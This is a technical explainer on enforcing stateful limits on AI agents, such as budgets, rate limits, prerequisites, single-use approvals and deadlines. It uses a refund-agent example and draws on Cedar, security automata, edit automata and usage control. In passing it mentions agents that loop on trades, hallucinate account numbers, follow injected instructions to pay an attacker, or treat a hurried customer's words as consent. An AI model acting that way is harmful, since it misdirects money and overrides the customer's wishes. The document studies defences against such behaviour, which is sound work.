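# Stateful limits on AI agents: budgets, rates, action sequences and exit conditions

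## What request-level authorization decides and what it cannot

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions that look up a customer, send a message or move money. In authorization, a component outside the model decides whether a call may go ahead. Most authorization systems judge each call separately, from the data that arrives with it. That data is enough to enforce a rule such as "no refund above $200", but not a daily budget, a limit on how many refunds go out in a few minutes, or an identity check that has to come before a payment, because these depend on what the agent has already done. Such limits are called stateful, and enforcing them requires keeping a record of earlier actions and consulting it before each new one.

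Older software had less need for stateful limits at the point of access. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), access controls could treat each action as an independent event because the application's fixed logic put the actions in the right order. An agent, however, picks its tools, their arguments and their order while it runs. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) find that sixty years of access-control design, starting with the early matrices of subjects, objects and rights, assumed that requests came from code the owner trusted. An agent's requests come from a model whose plan changes as the task unfolds and whose input may include text that an attacker wrote.

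### From a proposed call to an effect

Take a shop that lets an agent handle refunds. The shop has six rules:

- The agent may refund at most $200 per call.
- It may refund at most $1,000 in any 24 hours.
- It may make at most three refunds in five minutes.
- It must check the customer's identity before it refunds anything.
- A manager's approval is good for one refund.
- The agent must hand over to a person when the payment service becomes unreliable.

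A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the model responds with a structured proposal to call the refund tool for $150 on that order. The proposal has no effect outside the model until the orchestrator, the program that reads the model's output and invokes tools, acts on it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security controls belong at this boundary because the model has to go through the orchestrator. The orchestrator sends the call to an enforcement point, which holds it until a decision exists and then releases or refuses it. In AWS's product, the enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway evaluates each request before it allows or denies access. A policy engine does this evaluation by applying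 written rules to a description of the call and returning allow or deny. If the answer is allow, the gateway passes the call on and the payment service sends $150 from the shop's account.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the interface between the two components. A request contains a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action applies to) and an optional context, such as the time of day. The reply is true or false, sometimes with reasons. For the broken lamp, the subject is the agent, the action is a refund of $150 and the resource is the order. Request-level authorization decides each call using only this kind of data.

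AWS puts the engine outside both the agent and its tools for two reasons. Instructions in the model's prompt fail when an attacker injects other instructions or the model hallucinates. Checks inside each tool are more reliable, but an auditor has to find them across many code bases. Even with a separate engine, some fields of the request are less trustworthy than others. A customer's tier may come from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, but the refund amount comes from the model's own call. The policy can restrict that amount, but it may still be wrong for this customer.

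An attempt is a proposed call, whether or not the policy engine allows it, and an effect is the change in the world that an allowed call produces. A denied attempt has no effect, and an allowed one may have none if the payment service is down. A retry after a lost reply can pay the customer twice. Wei and Xiong list duplicated retries and unknown outcomes among the reasons authority depends on what has happened as well as on what the agent presents. They add that a permission names an interface but does not specify the consequence. For example, the right to send mail does not specify which mail the agent may send. The shop's $1,000 budget limits an effect, the money paid out, but the policy engine decides only on attempts.

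### Cedar and the case for keeping no state

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, and the language of the AgentCore policies described above. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, set out its design. A Cedar policy starts with the word permit or forbid, names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. The per-call cap of the refund agent takes two lines:

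```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. It denies any request without a matching permit, so the agent cannot use a tool that the shop's rules leave out.

Cedar policies are stateless, meaning that the engine keeps nothing from one decision to the next. AWS says that identical requests get the same decision whatever the state of the system. Cutler and colleagues state more exactly that the decision is the same for a given request, set of policies and entity store. The entity store holds the application's data about its users and resources, so the engine can read stored attributes of an order or a customer, but it cannot write them.

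Speed is one reason to design a security language this way. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that Cedar leaves out loops to bound the time a decision takes, which in the common case grows linearly with the size of the policy. It leaves out operations that change state so that an engine can evaluate many policies in parallel and a reader can consider them in any order. Developers report typical decision times below a millisecond.

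The larger reason is analysis. Cutler and colleagues built a compiler that turns Cedar policies into logical formulas for an automatic solver. The translation is sound, complete and decidable, which means that the solver always reaches an answer, raises no false alarms and misses no real difference between two policies. The questions they tested took 75.1 milliseconds on average to encode and solve. If someone at the shop raises the cap from $200 to $250, the solver can show that the new policy is more permissive and give a $225 refund as an example of what has changed. Real edits are harder to read. In an AWS example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an edit makes the exception apply only to orders of more than 200 units. The edit looks like a tightening, but it allows an order for 73 limited-edition units that the old rule blocked. AWS also shows a refund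 policy that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. Analysis finds both mistakes before any agent runs.

*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as a reason for using Cedar in OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. It also notes that Cedar is an open standard and offers a path to history-dependent policies.

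Rules that depend on an agent's past calls have been harder to analyze automatically. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that AWS built a separate language, Dogwood, for such rules because Cedar's analysis tools do not work with conditions on history. This limitation may be easing. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, describes a service, in preview since December 2026, that uses automated reasoning to find gaps and conflicts in agent rules. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson adds that Greenlight's rules can depend on earlier events in the task, and that its solver works through every order in which the agent could call its tools. The proofs assume that the tools' reports are accurate, so they do not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified",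 and some questions end without a result. Automatic analysis is therefore not limited to stateless rules, but for those rules it is complete and well understood.

### Repetition, reordering and joining

Under a stateless policy, the engine can only decide each request separately, because nothing about earlier requests enters the decision. Suppose the policies and stored data are fixed, and let A be the set of requests the engine allows. If an agent makes the requests r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in that order, the engine allows the whole sequence exactly when every request in it belongs to A.

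Any sequence made from members of A therefore passes, in any order and with any number of repeats. A history that passes will still pass if the agent repeats a call, swaps two calls, leaves some out, or appends another history that passes. A stateless policy can enforce a rule exactly only if histories that satisfy the rule still satisfy it after any of these changes.

Request-level authorization cannot enforce the $1,000 budget when requests repeat. A single $200 refund is within the shop's rules, so a policy that lets the agent do its job has to put it in A. The agent can then make ten such refunds, totaling $2,000, even though the sixth exceeds the budget by bringing the total to $1,200. The refunds would be for ten different orders, but that makes no difference because each request is individually in A.

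Lowering the cap per call would only delay the overrun. Repeated $50 refunds exceed the budget at the twenty-first call, and one-cent refunds exceed it at the 100,001st. Any positive amount will exceed the budget if repeated enough times, so the only stateless policy that always stays within it is one that refuses all refunds. A stateless policy that allows refunds also cannot enforce the limit of three in five minutes, because if it allows the first three it will allow an identical fourth.

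A stateless policy cannot require an identity check before a refund, because it accepts allowed calls in any order. To accept a check followed by a refund, the shop must include both calls in A. But then a refund followed by a check also passes, as does a refund with no check at all. The shop's only stateless options are to forbid the refund tool altogether or to let an agent use it without checking anyone's identity. Approvals have a similar weakness, since a policy that accepts an approval followed by one refund also accepts an approval followed by two.

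Parts of a history that each stay within a limit can exceed it when combined. Three $200 refunds in the morning and three in the afternoon total $600 each, which is within the budget, but the day's total of $1,200 exceeds it. The parts may also belong to different agents. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases, so per-agent limits do not enforce a limit for the whole task.

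AWS describes three agent failures in which every call would pass a stateless check, and the argument covers all three. In the first, a runaway agent executes dozens of trades in a loop, which is repetition. In the second, an agent approves an insurance claim and denies it within seconds, which is joining, since either call would be fine alone. In the third, an agent looks up a customer, hallucinates a different account number from the one returned, and transfers money to the wrong account. A transfer to that account would be legitimate if the lookup had returned it, so the transfer belongs to A, and the engine allows it even when the lookup returned a different account. The error is a mismatch between the lookup's output and the transfer's input, and neither request contains both.

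Sending the calls together does not solve this problem. *Authorization API 1.0* lets an enforcement point put several requests into one message, but Gazitt and colleagues define those requests as independent of each other. An enforcement point can ask the engine to stop at the first denial. That can reduce the number of answers, but each answer still depends only on its own request.

The same argument shows that stateless policies are good for enforcing rules about single calls. Every call in a passing history is in A, so such a rule holds over histories of any length, whatever the model plans and however many agents run at once. The $200 cap needs no shared record, so a missed update cannot break it. A shop that adds stateful limits would benefit from keeping its request-level rules underneath them.

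### Passing the running total as context

There is an easy reply to all this. The enforcement point can add up the refunds of the last 24 hours and send the total along with the request. Cedar can do the arithmetic:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 200 &&
  context.refunded24h + context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

The reply is correct but incomplete. If the total supplied with each request is accurate, this policy permits five refunds of $200 and denies the sixth, which would raise the total from $1,000 to $1,200. The repetition argument no longer applies, because the six requests have different totals even though the refund amount is the same. The total could also reach the engine as an attribute of the agent in the entity store, which is why the exact wording of Cutler and colleagues' guarantee matters. In either case, somebody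 has added a summary of the history to the engine's inputs.

The reply leaves open who ensures that the total is correct. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, writes this workaround out as code. The application reads the amount spent so far and passes it to the policy engine. If the engine returns "allow", the application commits the transfer and then adds the amount to the record. The engine takes part in only one of these steps. It receives a value but does not necessarily control the state that the value came from or the updates that may make it out of date. Cedar could not do the bookkeeping itself, because it has no operation that changes an attribute.

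Errors in the steps around the engine can let through a refund that exceeds the limit. If one refund is missing from the record, the request for the sixth gives the total so far as $800 instead of $1,000. The engine allows it, which is correct for the number it received, and the shop has then refunded $1,200. If the model fills in the total as one of the request's arguments, the limit is only as reliable as the model. Another refund may also go through after the system reads the total but before it makes the payment, so the system acts on an authorization based on an outdated total. Peng calls this failure stale authorization.

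A solver can automatically prove that the policy above never allows a request in which the two numbers add up to more than 1,000. The proof covers every value the field could hold, but it does not establish that the value in a given request is true.

The shop's other rules admit the same treatment, and each leaves the caller with a fact to maintain:

| Rule | Value the caller would supply | Events that must change the value |
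|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in any 24 hours | Dollars refunded in the last 24 hours | A refund; an old refund reaching the end of the window |
| Three refunds in five minutes | Number of refunds in the last five minutes | A refund; an old refund reaching the end of the window |
| Identity check first | Whether this customer has passed a check | A successful check; a change of customer |
| One refund per approval | Whether the approval is still unused | The refund that uses it |
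| Handover when the payment service becomes unreliable | A status for the payment service | Failed and successful payments |

Single-use approvals are the clearest example. A Cedar policy can require an unused approval, but something else has to mark each approval as used, every time.

Peng uses the term "stateful policy" only for a rule that reads changing state maintained by the governed system, such as a team's accumulated spending from earlier actions, as well as the current request. By this standard, the policy with the running total is a stateless program inside a stateful system. Whether the limit holds depends on the system and can't be determined from the policy text. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems are stateless and expect the enforcement point to pass in every relevant attribute. Their standard leaves the management of state out of scope, so this usual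 division of labour gives little help in establishing whether the limit holds.

The workaround may still be enough for a shop with a single agent that issues one refund at a time, through one gateway, with the total in the shop's own ledger. Some products already do part of the bookkeeping. Peng mentions Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, which both include cost limits that track spending. In usage control, an older line of work, attributes change as a result of use, and the access model itself includes those changes.

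### Conditions on the clock and conditions on history

A rule can depend on the current time and still be stateless. AWS gives the example of a Cedar policy that forbids a refund more than 90 days after the order date. The engine compares the order date with the current time, which the system supplies in the context. The decision changes as time passes, but it doesn't depend on anything the agent has done. AWS's *Temporal policies* documentation likewise distinguishes time-based conditions, which depend on the wall clock, from temporal conditions, which depend on the events of a session.

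Time-based conditions do not limit repetition either. A policy that permits refunds only between nine and five still allows as many refunds as the agent can send during those hours.

The agent also must not be able to set the clock. Peng's design takes the time from the system that holds the policy state and ignores any clock the caller supplies. AWS's 90-day policy compares the current time with the order date, but the order date is one of the tool's inputs, which AWS says originate in the model's call. An agent that gives the wrong date could therefore get an old order past the rule even if the clock is accurate. The shop can avoid this by reading the date from its own record of the order.

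The shop's identity check and single-use approval need a record but no clock, unless the shop makes them expire. The budget needs both. If the agent makes its five $200 refunds between 9:50 and 10:10 on Monday morning, never more than three in five minutes, a sixth request at 9:45 on Tuesday must fail. The same request is acceptable at 10:15, although the agent has done nothing in between.

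## Turning a written rule into a constraint on history

A history is the ordered record of an agent's events so far (formal papers call it a trace). A monitor is a program that reads the history event by event and reports whether a stated rule holds. To write a monitor, the shop needs a test that gives a definite answer for every history the agent could produce. "At most $1,000 in any 24 hours" is not precise enough, because two careful programmers could implement it and get different answers for the same afternoon's refunds.

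### What the English leaves open

The first step is to decide which events count. Suppose the agent proposes a $200 refund, the payment service times out, and a second try succeeds. Counting attempts charges $400 to the budget, and counting confirmed successes charges $200. But if the first payment also went through, the shop has paid $400. A limit on money should therefore count successful payments, and treat a payment with an unknown outcome as successful until someone has checked it. A limit meant to catch a runaway loop should count attempts, because an agent that proposes fifty refunds in a minute is malfunctioning even if the enforcement point refuses them all. The identity check should count only if it succeeds, so a timeout should be treated as no check.

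The definition of an event must also cover every route to the same effect. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the rule's author has found every way the program can send a message. Similarly, if canceling an order at the shop triggers an automatic refund, the sum must include that refund as well as those made through the refund tool.

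The choice of window matters just as much. If the budget applied to each calendar day, the agent could make five $200 refunds in the twenty minutes before midnight and five more in the twenty minutes after. It would pay out $2,000 in forty minutes without breaking the budget or the rate limit. The shop's wording, "any 24 hours", prevents this.

A limit also has to be defined for particular agents or customers. The budget should cover all copies of the agent together, since with per-agent limits the total allowed grows with each copy. An identity check is valid only for the customer who was checked, so it must not carry over when a conversation moves on to somebody else's order.

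Finally, the shop has to decide what resets the count. Only the passage of time should reduce the budget's running sum. A passed identity check might lapse after half an hour or at the end of the session, which is the group of calls that share one history. If a new session clears the count, an agent that can open sessions can clear its own count.

These choices make the budget longer but much harder to misread. The requested refund, plus every payment to a customer in the preceding 24 hours that succeeded or has an unknown outcome, across all tools and sessions, must total at most $1,000.

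Such choices can change whether a large share of calls count as violations. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran an agent on a simulated airline service desk whose policy required the customer's confirmation before a change. With nothing enforcing the policy, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls violated it. Under a looser reading, in which one confirmation could cover a batch of changes, the figure was 36.8%.

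Yu and colleagues also had a language model translate the written policies into machine-enforceable rules, and many of the rules could not have worked. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could get past the first step. It required confirmation for eight read-only tools, so a customer would have had to approve checking a flight's status. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of those for a retail shop for structural defects like these. Someone writing rules by hand can do the most useful of these checks without software, by confirming that the call that satisfies each prerequisite is allowed while that prerequisite is still unmet.

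Some rules depend on what a person's words mean. *Concordat* (2026) discusses an airline agent that needs an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. A customer in a hurry who tells the agent to stop asking and get on with it has not said yes, but a helpful model may treat this as permission. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) puts rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class that its monitors cannot decide. The shop can avoid this problem for approvals by recording each one as an event. The manager presses a button in the shop's own system, which writes an approval with a number, an order and an amount, so the monitor doesn't have to interpret what the manager said.

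### Kinds of constraint and the memory they need

An agent's history grows without limit, but a monitor can check most rules with only a small summary of it. A monitor has to distinguish two histories only if some later sequence of events would be acceptable after one and unacceptable after the other. For the identity check, all histories in which the same customers have passed are equivalent, so the monitor only has to keep a list of those customers.

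The table applies this test to eleven kinds of constraint. The rate, running sum, prerequisite, one-use approval and exit condition come from the shop's own rules. "Unreliable" is taken to mean three payment failures in a row. The other six are rules the shop might add.

| Kind | Version for the refund agent | Least the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Call count | At most 20 refunds in a session | A number from 0 to 20 |
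| Rate | At most three refunds in five minutes | The times of the last three refunds |
| Running sum | At most $1,000 in any 24 hours | The time and amount of each refund in the last 24 hours |
| Prerequisite | An identity check before any refund | Which customers have passed |
| Freshness | An identity check no more than 30 minutes old | The time of each customer's latest successful check |
| One-use approval | A manager's approval is good for one refund | Which approvals are unused |
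| Cool-down | No refund for 15 minutes after a failed identity check | The time of each customer's latest failed check |
| Mutual exclusion | No two agents work on the same order at once | Which agent holds each open order |
| Value seen earlier | Refund only to an account that the order lookup returned | The accounts returned for each order |
| Obligation | Notify the customer after a refund | Which refunds still lack a notice, and since when if there is a deadline |
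| Exit condition | Hand over to a person after three payment failures in a row | The number of failures in a row, and whether the handover has begun |

To track the running sum, a monitor must store more than a single total, because it needs to know when each refund leaves the 24-hour window. If the agent refunds $600 on Monday, the total that evening is the same whether the refund was made in the morning or the afternoon. But at noon on Tuesday, the agent can refund $1,000 if it was made in the morning and only $400 if it was made in the afternoon. The monitor can keep a list of recent refunds, which the shop's rate limit of three in five minutes caps at 864 in 24 hours. A later section covers ways to keep the window that use less memory. In theory, some rules need memory that grows forever. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of all its earlier values,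 but sees no reason to expect real security policies to need much storage.

A refund request contains its amount, so the monitor can add it to the sum before deciding whether to allow the request. Other amounts are known only after the call ends. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that this is true of the number of tokens (the units of text by which model use is measured) that a model call consumes. An external monitor can still stop the agent once the total passes the limit, but the last call may have exceeded it by as much as a single call can consume.

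Prerequisite, freshness and one-use approval rules all require an earlier event, but a prerequisite stays satisfied, a fresh check expires with time, and a one-use approval expires once it is used. "With a manager's approval" could mean any of these, so whoever writes the rule has to choose. The earlier event must also concern the same thing as the later one. In the rule language of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a rule that a file must be opened before it is read also requires the two file names to match. If the shop left out the corresponding condition, checking one customer's identity would allow refunds to every customer.

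Mutual exclusion concerns work in progress, which Peng calls an exclusive claim, so the monitor must detect both when the work starts and when it ends. If an agent crashes while it holds an order, nobody else can work on that order until something releases it.

A rule that compares a value with those seen earlier can address the hallucinated account number from the previous section. *Sapien* (2026) writes such rules as patterns over sequences of tool calls, in which a variable can take a value from one call's result and compare it with a later call's argument. Yu and colleagues found that this kind of rule also covers many attacks in a banking test where attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. For seven of the nine attack goals, the relevant check was whether the user had named the receiving account. Their rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named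 or that appeared in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked a legitimate bill, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill itself. The rule's author therefore has to specify which sources of account numbers are acceptable, since an attacker can supply a number if the shop accepts them from customers' emails.

### How often developers write such rules

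Developers often give coding agents rules about the order of actions. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied CLAUDE.md and AGENT.md files, which tell agents how to behave in a code repository. They collected public GitHub repositories with such files, concentrating on AI-agent projects created or actively maintained in 2026, and removed those that contained no code, were inactive, had fake popularity ratings or were stubs. They then extracted the statements about what an agent may execute. Ordering rules, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests, appeared in 90% of the repositories. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface.

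The 90% is a share of repositories, so a repository with one ordering rule counts as much as one with fifty. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, applied similar filters and also counted individual statements. Their sample from May 2026 had 64 repositories and 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on an action. They called a rule "cross-event" if it depended on the order of operations or on where data had come from. Such rules appeared in 81% of the repositories but made up only 16% of all rules. Another 29% depended on only a single event, 38% required looking inside files, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style. Most projects therefore need some stateful enforcement, but only for a minority of their rules.

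Zheng and colleagues had people review a sample of 100 labeled statements. Zhang and colleagues' account of their study omits how many repositories they analyzed and how they checked their classification, so it is hard to judge how precise the 90% is. The two studies' similar filters may also have picked many of the same projects, so the results confirm each other less strongly than results from independent samples would.

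Neither sample can show how common budgets, approvals or identity checks are among agents that handle money. The files come from public software projects, where the typical ordering rule protects code quality. A company's rules for a refund agent would be in private documents. The files also show only what developers asked for. An agent may ignore the instruction, and a developer may have written it without expecting anyone to enforce it.

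Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest that stateful rules need the most work before a machine can enforce them. Of the cross-event rules, 95% referred to something the text did not specify, compared with 58% of the rules about file contents. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not name the command that runs the tests, so somebody has to supply it.

### What refusing calls can enforce

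A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the violation. "No refund before an identity check" is a safety property because the agent breaks it the moment it issues a refund without a prior check. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, and no finite history alone can show that it has failed. "The agent must eventually notify the customer" is a liveness property because the agent could still send the notice, however long the customer has waited.

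Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program can enforce safety properties and nothing else. The monitor sees each step just before it happens and knows only the steps up to that point. The argument goes as follows:

1. The monitor judges a run from that run alone, so the rule must do so too. This excludes some rules about leaked secrets, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different.
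2. The monitor cannot rely on a later event to repair an unacceptable history, because the program might stop before that event. It has to reject the history at once, and with it every continuation. Therefore, if a history h is unacceptable, h followed by anything must also be unacceptable.
3. The monitor can reject a run only at some particular step. Therefore every unacceptable run, even an endless one, must have a finite beginning that is already unacceptable.

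A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider describes monitors for such rules as security automata. A security automaton has a state, which summarizes the history, and transitions, which specify how each permitted event changes the state. The shop's identity rule needs a set of customers and three transitions:

```
state:  checked = {}

identity check passes for c       ->  add c to checked
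refund to c, if c is in checked   ->  no change
any event that is not a refund    ->  no change
```

The second use of "no change" must exclude successful identity checks, which the first transition handles. A refund to an unchecked customer matches no transition, so Schneider's monitor terminates the program. An enforcement point usually refuses the call instead and lets the agent try something else. Schneider notes that this option does not let monitors enforce any additional rules. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that automatically turns safety rules written in a formal logic into monitors that refuse actions.

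Safety properties are also easy to combine. The shop can enforce all its rules together by running a separate monitor for each one and refusing a call if any monitor rejects it. It can also replace a rule with a stricter one and keep the original guarantee, but it will then refuse some legitimate calls. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every call satisfies every safety property but blocks all legitimate calls too.

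Nearly all the rows in the table are safety properties that the shop can enforce this way, because the violation would be a refund or an agent taking up an order, and the enforcement point can refuse either. Notifying the customer is an obligation rather than a safety property. The exit condition includes both, since refusing further refunds after the third payment failure is a safety property and getting a person to take over is an obligation.

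### What a deadline adds

Adding a deadline to the obligation lets the shop see when the agent has broken it. Suppose the agent must notify the customer within ten minutes of a refund, and it makes a refund at 10:00. If the history contains no notice by 10:10, the agent has broken the rule, and a notice at 10:15 does not undo the breach. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, and a monitor can raise an alarm at 10:10.

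The monitor still cannot prevent the breach by refusing calls, because the rule is broken when the clock reaches 10:10. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates controllable actions, which a monitor can stop, from actions that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One rule in the paper forbids a login for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. Another requires a delivery within three time units of a request. Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce the second, because a tick violates it. The shop's cool-down is like the first rule and its notification deadline is like the second.

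Schneider points out that a limit in steps works where a limit in seconds fails. The shop could require the agent to notify the customer before it makes any other call. The enforcement point would then refuse every other call until the agent sends the notice. In Schneider's similar example, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except provide the service. This rule gives the agent a strong reason to send the notice, but the agent may still stop without sending it.

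The shop also has to decide whether a session that ends at 10:04 with no notice breaks the rule. Under Basin and colleagues' delivery rule, a system that stops before the deadline has not committed a violation. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) discusses a similar rule, that a program must release a resource within ten steps, and counts a run that ends without the release as a violation. The second reading is better for the refund agent because the customer is still waiting for the notice.

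### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor can do more about obligations if it can act as well as refuse. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that edit the stream of actions between a program and the outside world. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. Fuentes Carranza and Fong (2018), in *Brokering Policies and Execution Monitors for IoT Middleware*, write the edit automaton as a function that takes the current state q and the next action a, and returns a new state q′ and a list of actions w:

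δ(q, a) = (q′, w)

If w is empty, the monitor has suppressed the action. If w contains only a, the action passes unchanged. If w contains a single different action, the monitor has replaced a. If w contains more than one action, the monitor has inserted something.

Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that everything it lets out satisfies the rule, and transparency means that a run that already satisfies the rule keeps its meaning. An edit automaton can meet both requirements for any rule that a program can check on finite runs. It holds back every action until the history satisfies the rule, then releases the whole batch. In their example, when a customer takes apples at a market, the monitor holds back that action until the customer pays, then releases both. In the shop, the monitor would hold a refund until the agent had written the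 notice, then send both.

This would often fail with a real agent, because the agent needs the result of one call before it can make the next. For example, it cannot write a truthful notice until it knows whether the payment succeeded. To address this, Ligatti and colleagues offer a stricter definition for interactive programs, which requires the monitor to pass each acceptable action before it considers the next. Under that definition, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, as an agent may. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) repeats a related warning from Ligatti's later work: a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have gone out.

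The practical benefit of a monitor therefore depends on the action. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both or only watch. The refund agent's enforcement point can block a refund but should not insert one, and it can only watch the clock and the payment service's failures. Khoury and Hallé list sending an email among the actions that a monitor can block but not insert. That makes sense if the agent has to compose the message, but if the shop prepares a standard notice in advance, the enforcement point can send it without the agent.

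The same condition applies in industrial control. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, put edit automata on separate hardware between the controllers of a simulated water-treatment plant and the equipment those controllers operate. The automata drop wrong commands from controllers infected with malware and issue correct commands when a controller fails to send them. This works because the designers know from the physics of the plant which commands are correct. A monitor for an AI agent can similarly supply a standard notice, since its text is known in advance, but not the right amount for a disputed refund.

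Insertion makes the notification deadline enforceable in ordinary conditions. If the agent has sent nothing by 10:09, the enforcement point sends the standard notice, triggered by its own clock. If the agent then sends its own notice at 10:12, the customer gets two messages, which is a small nuisance. Ligatti and colleagues allow insertion in exactly this kind of case, where repeating an action makes no important difference. It would be a mistake to treat a refund the same way. The guarantee still depends on the mail service, so the shop should keep the alarm at 10:10 and refuse further refunds while a notice is overdue.

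## Usage control, in which permissions change as they are used

Usage control is a form of access control in which using a permission can change it, and the system can withdraw a permission while somebody is using it. In older models, a right to read a file lasts until somebody revokes it, no matter how many times it is used. A budget for refunds can't work this way, because each refund leaves less for the next. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) combined both features in one model, UCON, on which later work builds. Many of the paper's examples come from digital rights management, where a customer may have the right to print an e-book twice or pay for music by the hour.

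### The parts of the model

UCON has eight components. Three of them, the subject, object and right, correspond to the subject, resource and action of an ordinary authorization request. Subjects and objects each have attributes, which are stored values such as a role, a price or a remaining balance. The last three components, which give the model the letters ABC, decide whether the use may go ahead:

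- **Authorizations** test the attributes of the subject and object against the requested right. The shop's budget is an authorization, since it compares a refund with the amount the agent has left.
- **Obligations** are actions that somebody must perform before or during the use. This need not be the person making the request. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a doctor may operate only after the patient has agreed to a consent form.
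- **Conditions** test the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system.

An attribute is immutable if only an administrator can change it, and mutable if the system changes it as a result of use. The refund agent's role is immutable and its remaining budget is mutable. Evaluating a condition never changes an attribute.

The three components overlap. Park and Sandhu write the rule "a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present" in three ways, once with each component. For the shop, the choice affects who keeps the record. "The payment service is up" can be a condition that the system reads. "Three payment failures in a row" depends on the agent's own payment history, so the shop needs a mutable attribute that rises by one after each failure and returns to zero after a success.

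The shop must notify a customer after a refund. Park and Sandhu call such a duty a global obligation and leave it out of UCON's core model, because the notice comes too late to affect the decision on that refund. The shop can still make later refunds depend on the notice by storing "notice overdue" as an attribute.

### Sixteen core models

The system can decide before the use starts, while it is under way, or both. For an authorization before use, Park and Sandhu write:

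allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject, o the object, r the right, and ATT(s) and ATT(o) their attributes. The arrow runs from "allowed" to the test, so passing the test is necessary but may not be sufficient, and other rules can still refuse the request. For an authorization during use, they write:

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

If the test stops being true, the system ends the use. Updates to attributes can also come before, during or after the use. Combining these choices gives the core models, whose names end in 0 for no update and in 1, 2 or 3 for an update before, during or after:

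| What decides, and when | No update | Update before use | Update during use | Update after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization before use | preA0 | preA1 | | preA3 |
| Authorization during use | onA0 | onA1 | onA2 | onA3 |
| Obligation before use | preB0 | preB1 | | preB3 |
| Obligation during use | onB0 | onB1 | onB2 | onB3 |
| Condition before use | preC0 | | | |
| Condition during use | onC0 | | | |

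The condition rows have no updates by definition. Park and Sandhu thought the combinations in the other two gaps were unlikely to be useful. If the system decides only before the use, an update during the use can affect only later requests, so the update might as well wait until the use ends. Lazouski's *Access and Usage Control in Grid* (2011) instead fills every cell, for a total of 24 models. Real policies usually combine several models.

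Most older forms of access control fit in preA0, the simplest cell. In mandatory access control, a user may read a document if the user's clearance is at least as high as the document's classification. With an access control list, the user's name and the requested right must appear on the object's list. In role-based access control, at least one of the user's roles must carry the permission. All three check attributes without changing them, and so does the shop's $200 cap.

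Some older policies require a record of past activity, which UCON keeps by updating attributes before use. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which prevents conflicts of interest, a consultant who has read one bank's files may not read a competing bank's. The system adds each company to the consultant's attributes before granting access and checks later requests against that list. Researchers had studied such policies separately for years. UCON gives them a common notation, but a system still has to store the list and keep it correct.

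### One usage from request to end

*Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, defines UCON precisely in the temporal logic of actions, Leslie Lamport's language for describing how systems change. In this logic, a state gives a value to every variable, and an action relates an old state to a new one. A prime marks the new value, so remaining′ = remaining − 150 means that the remaining budget falls by $150. Lamport's logic has operators for the future, such as "always" and "eventually". The paper adds operators for the past, including "once", which means "at some earlier moment". The next section explains how to write rules with these operators.

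Each usage is in one of six states:

```
initial --> requesting --> accessing --> end
                |              |
                v              v
             denied         revoked
```

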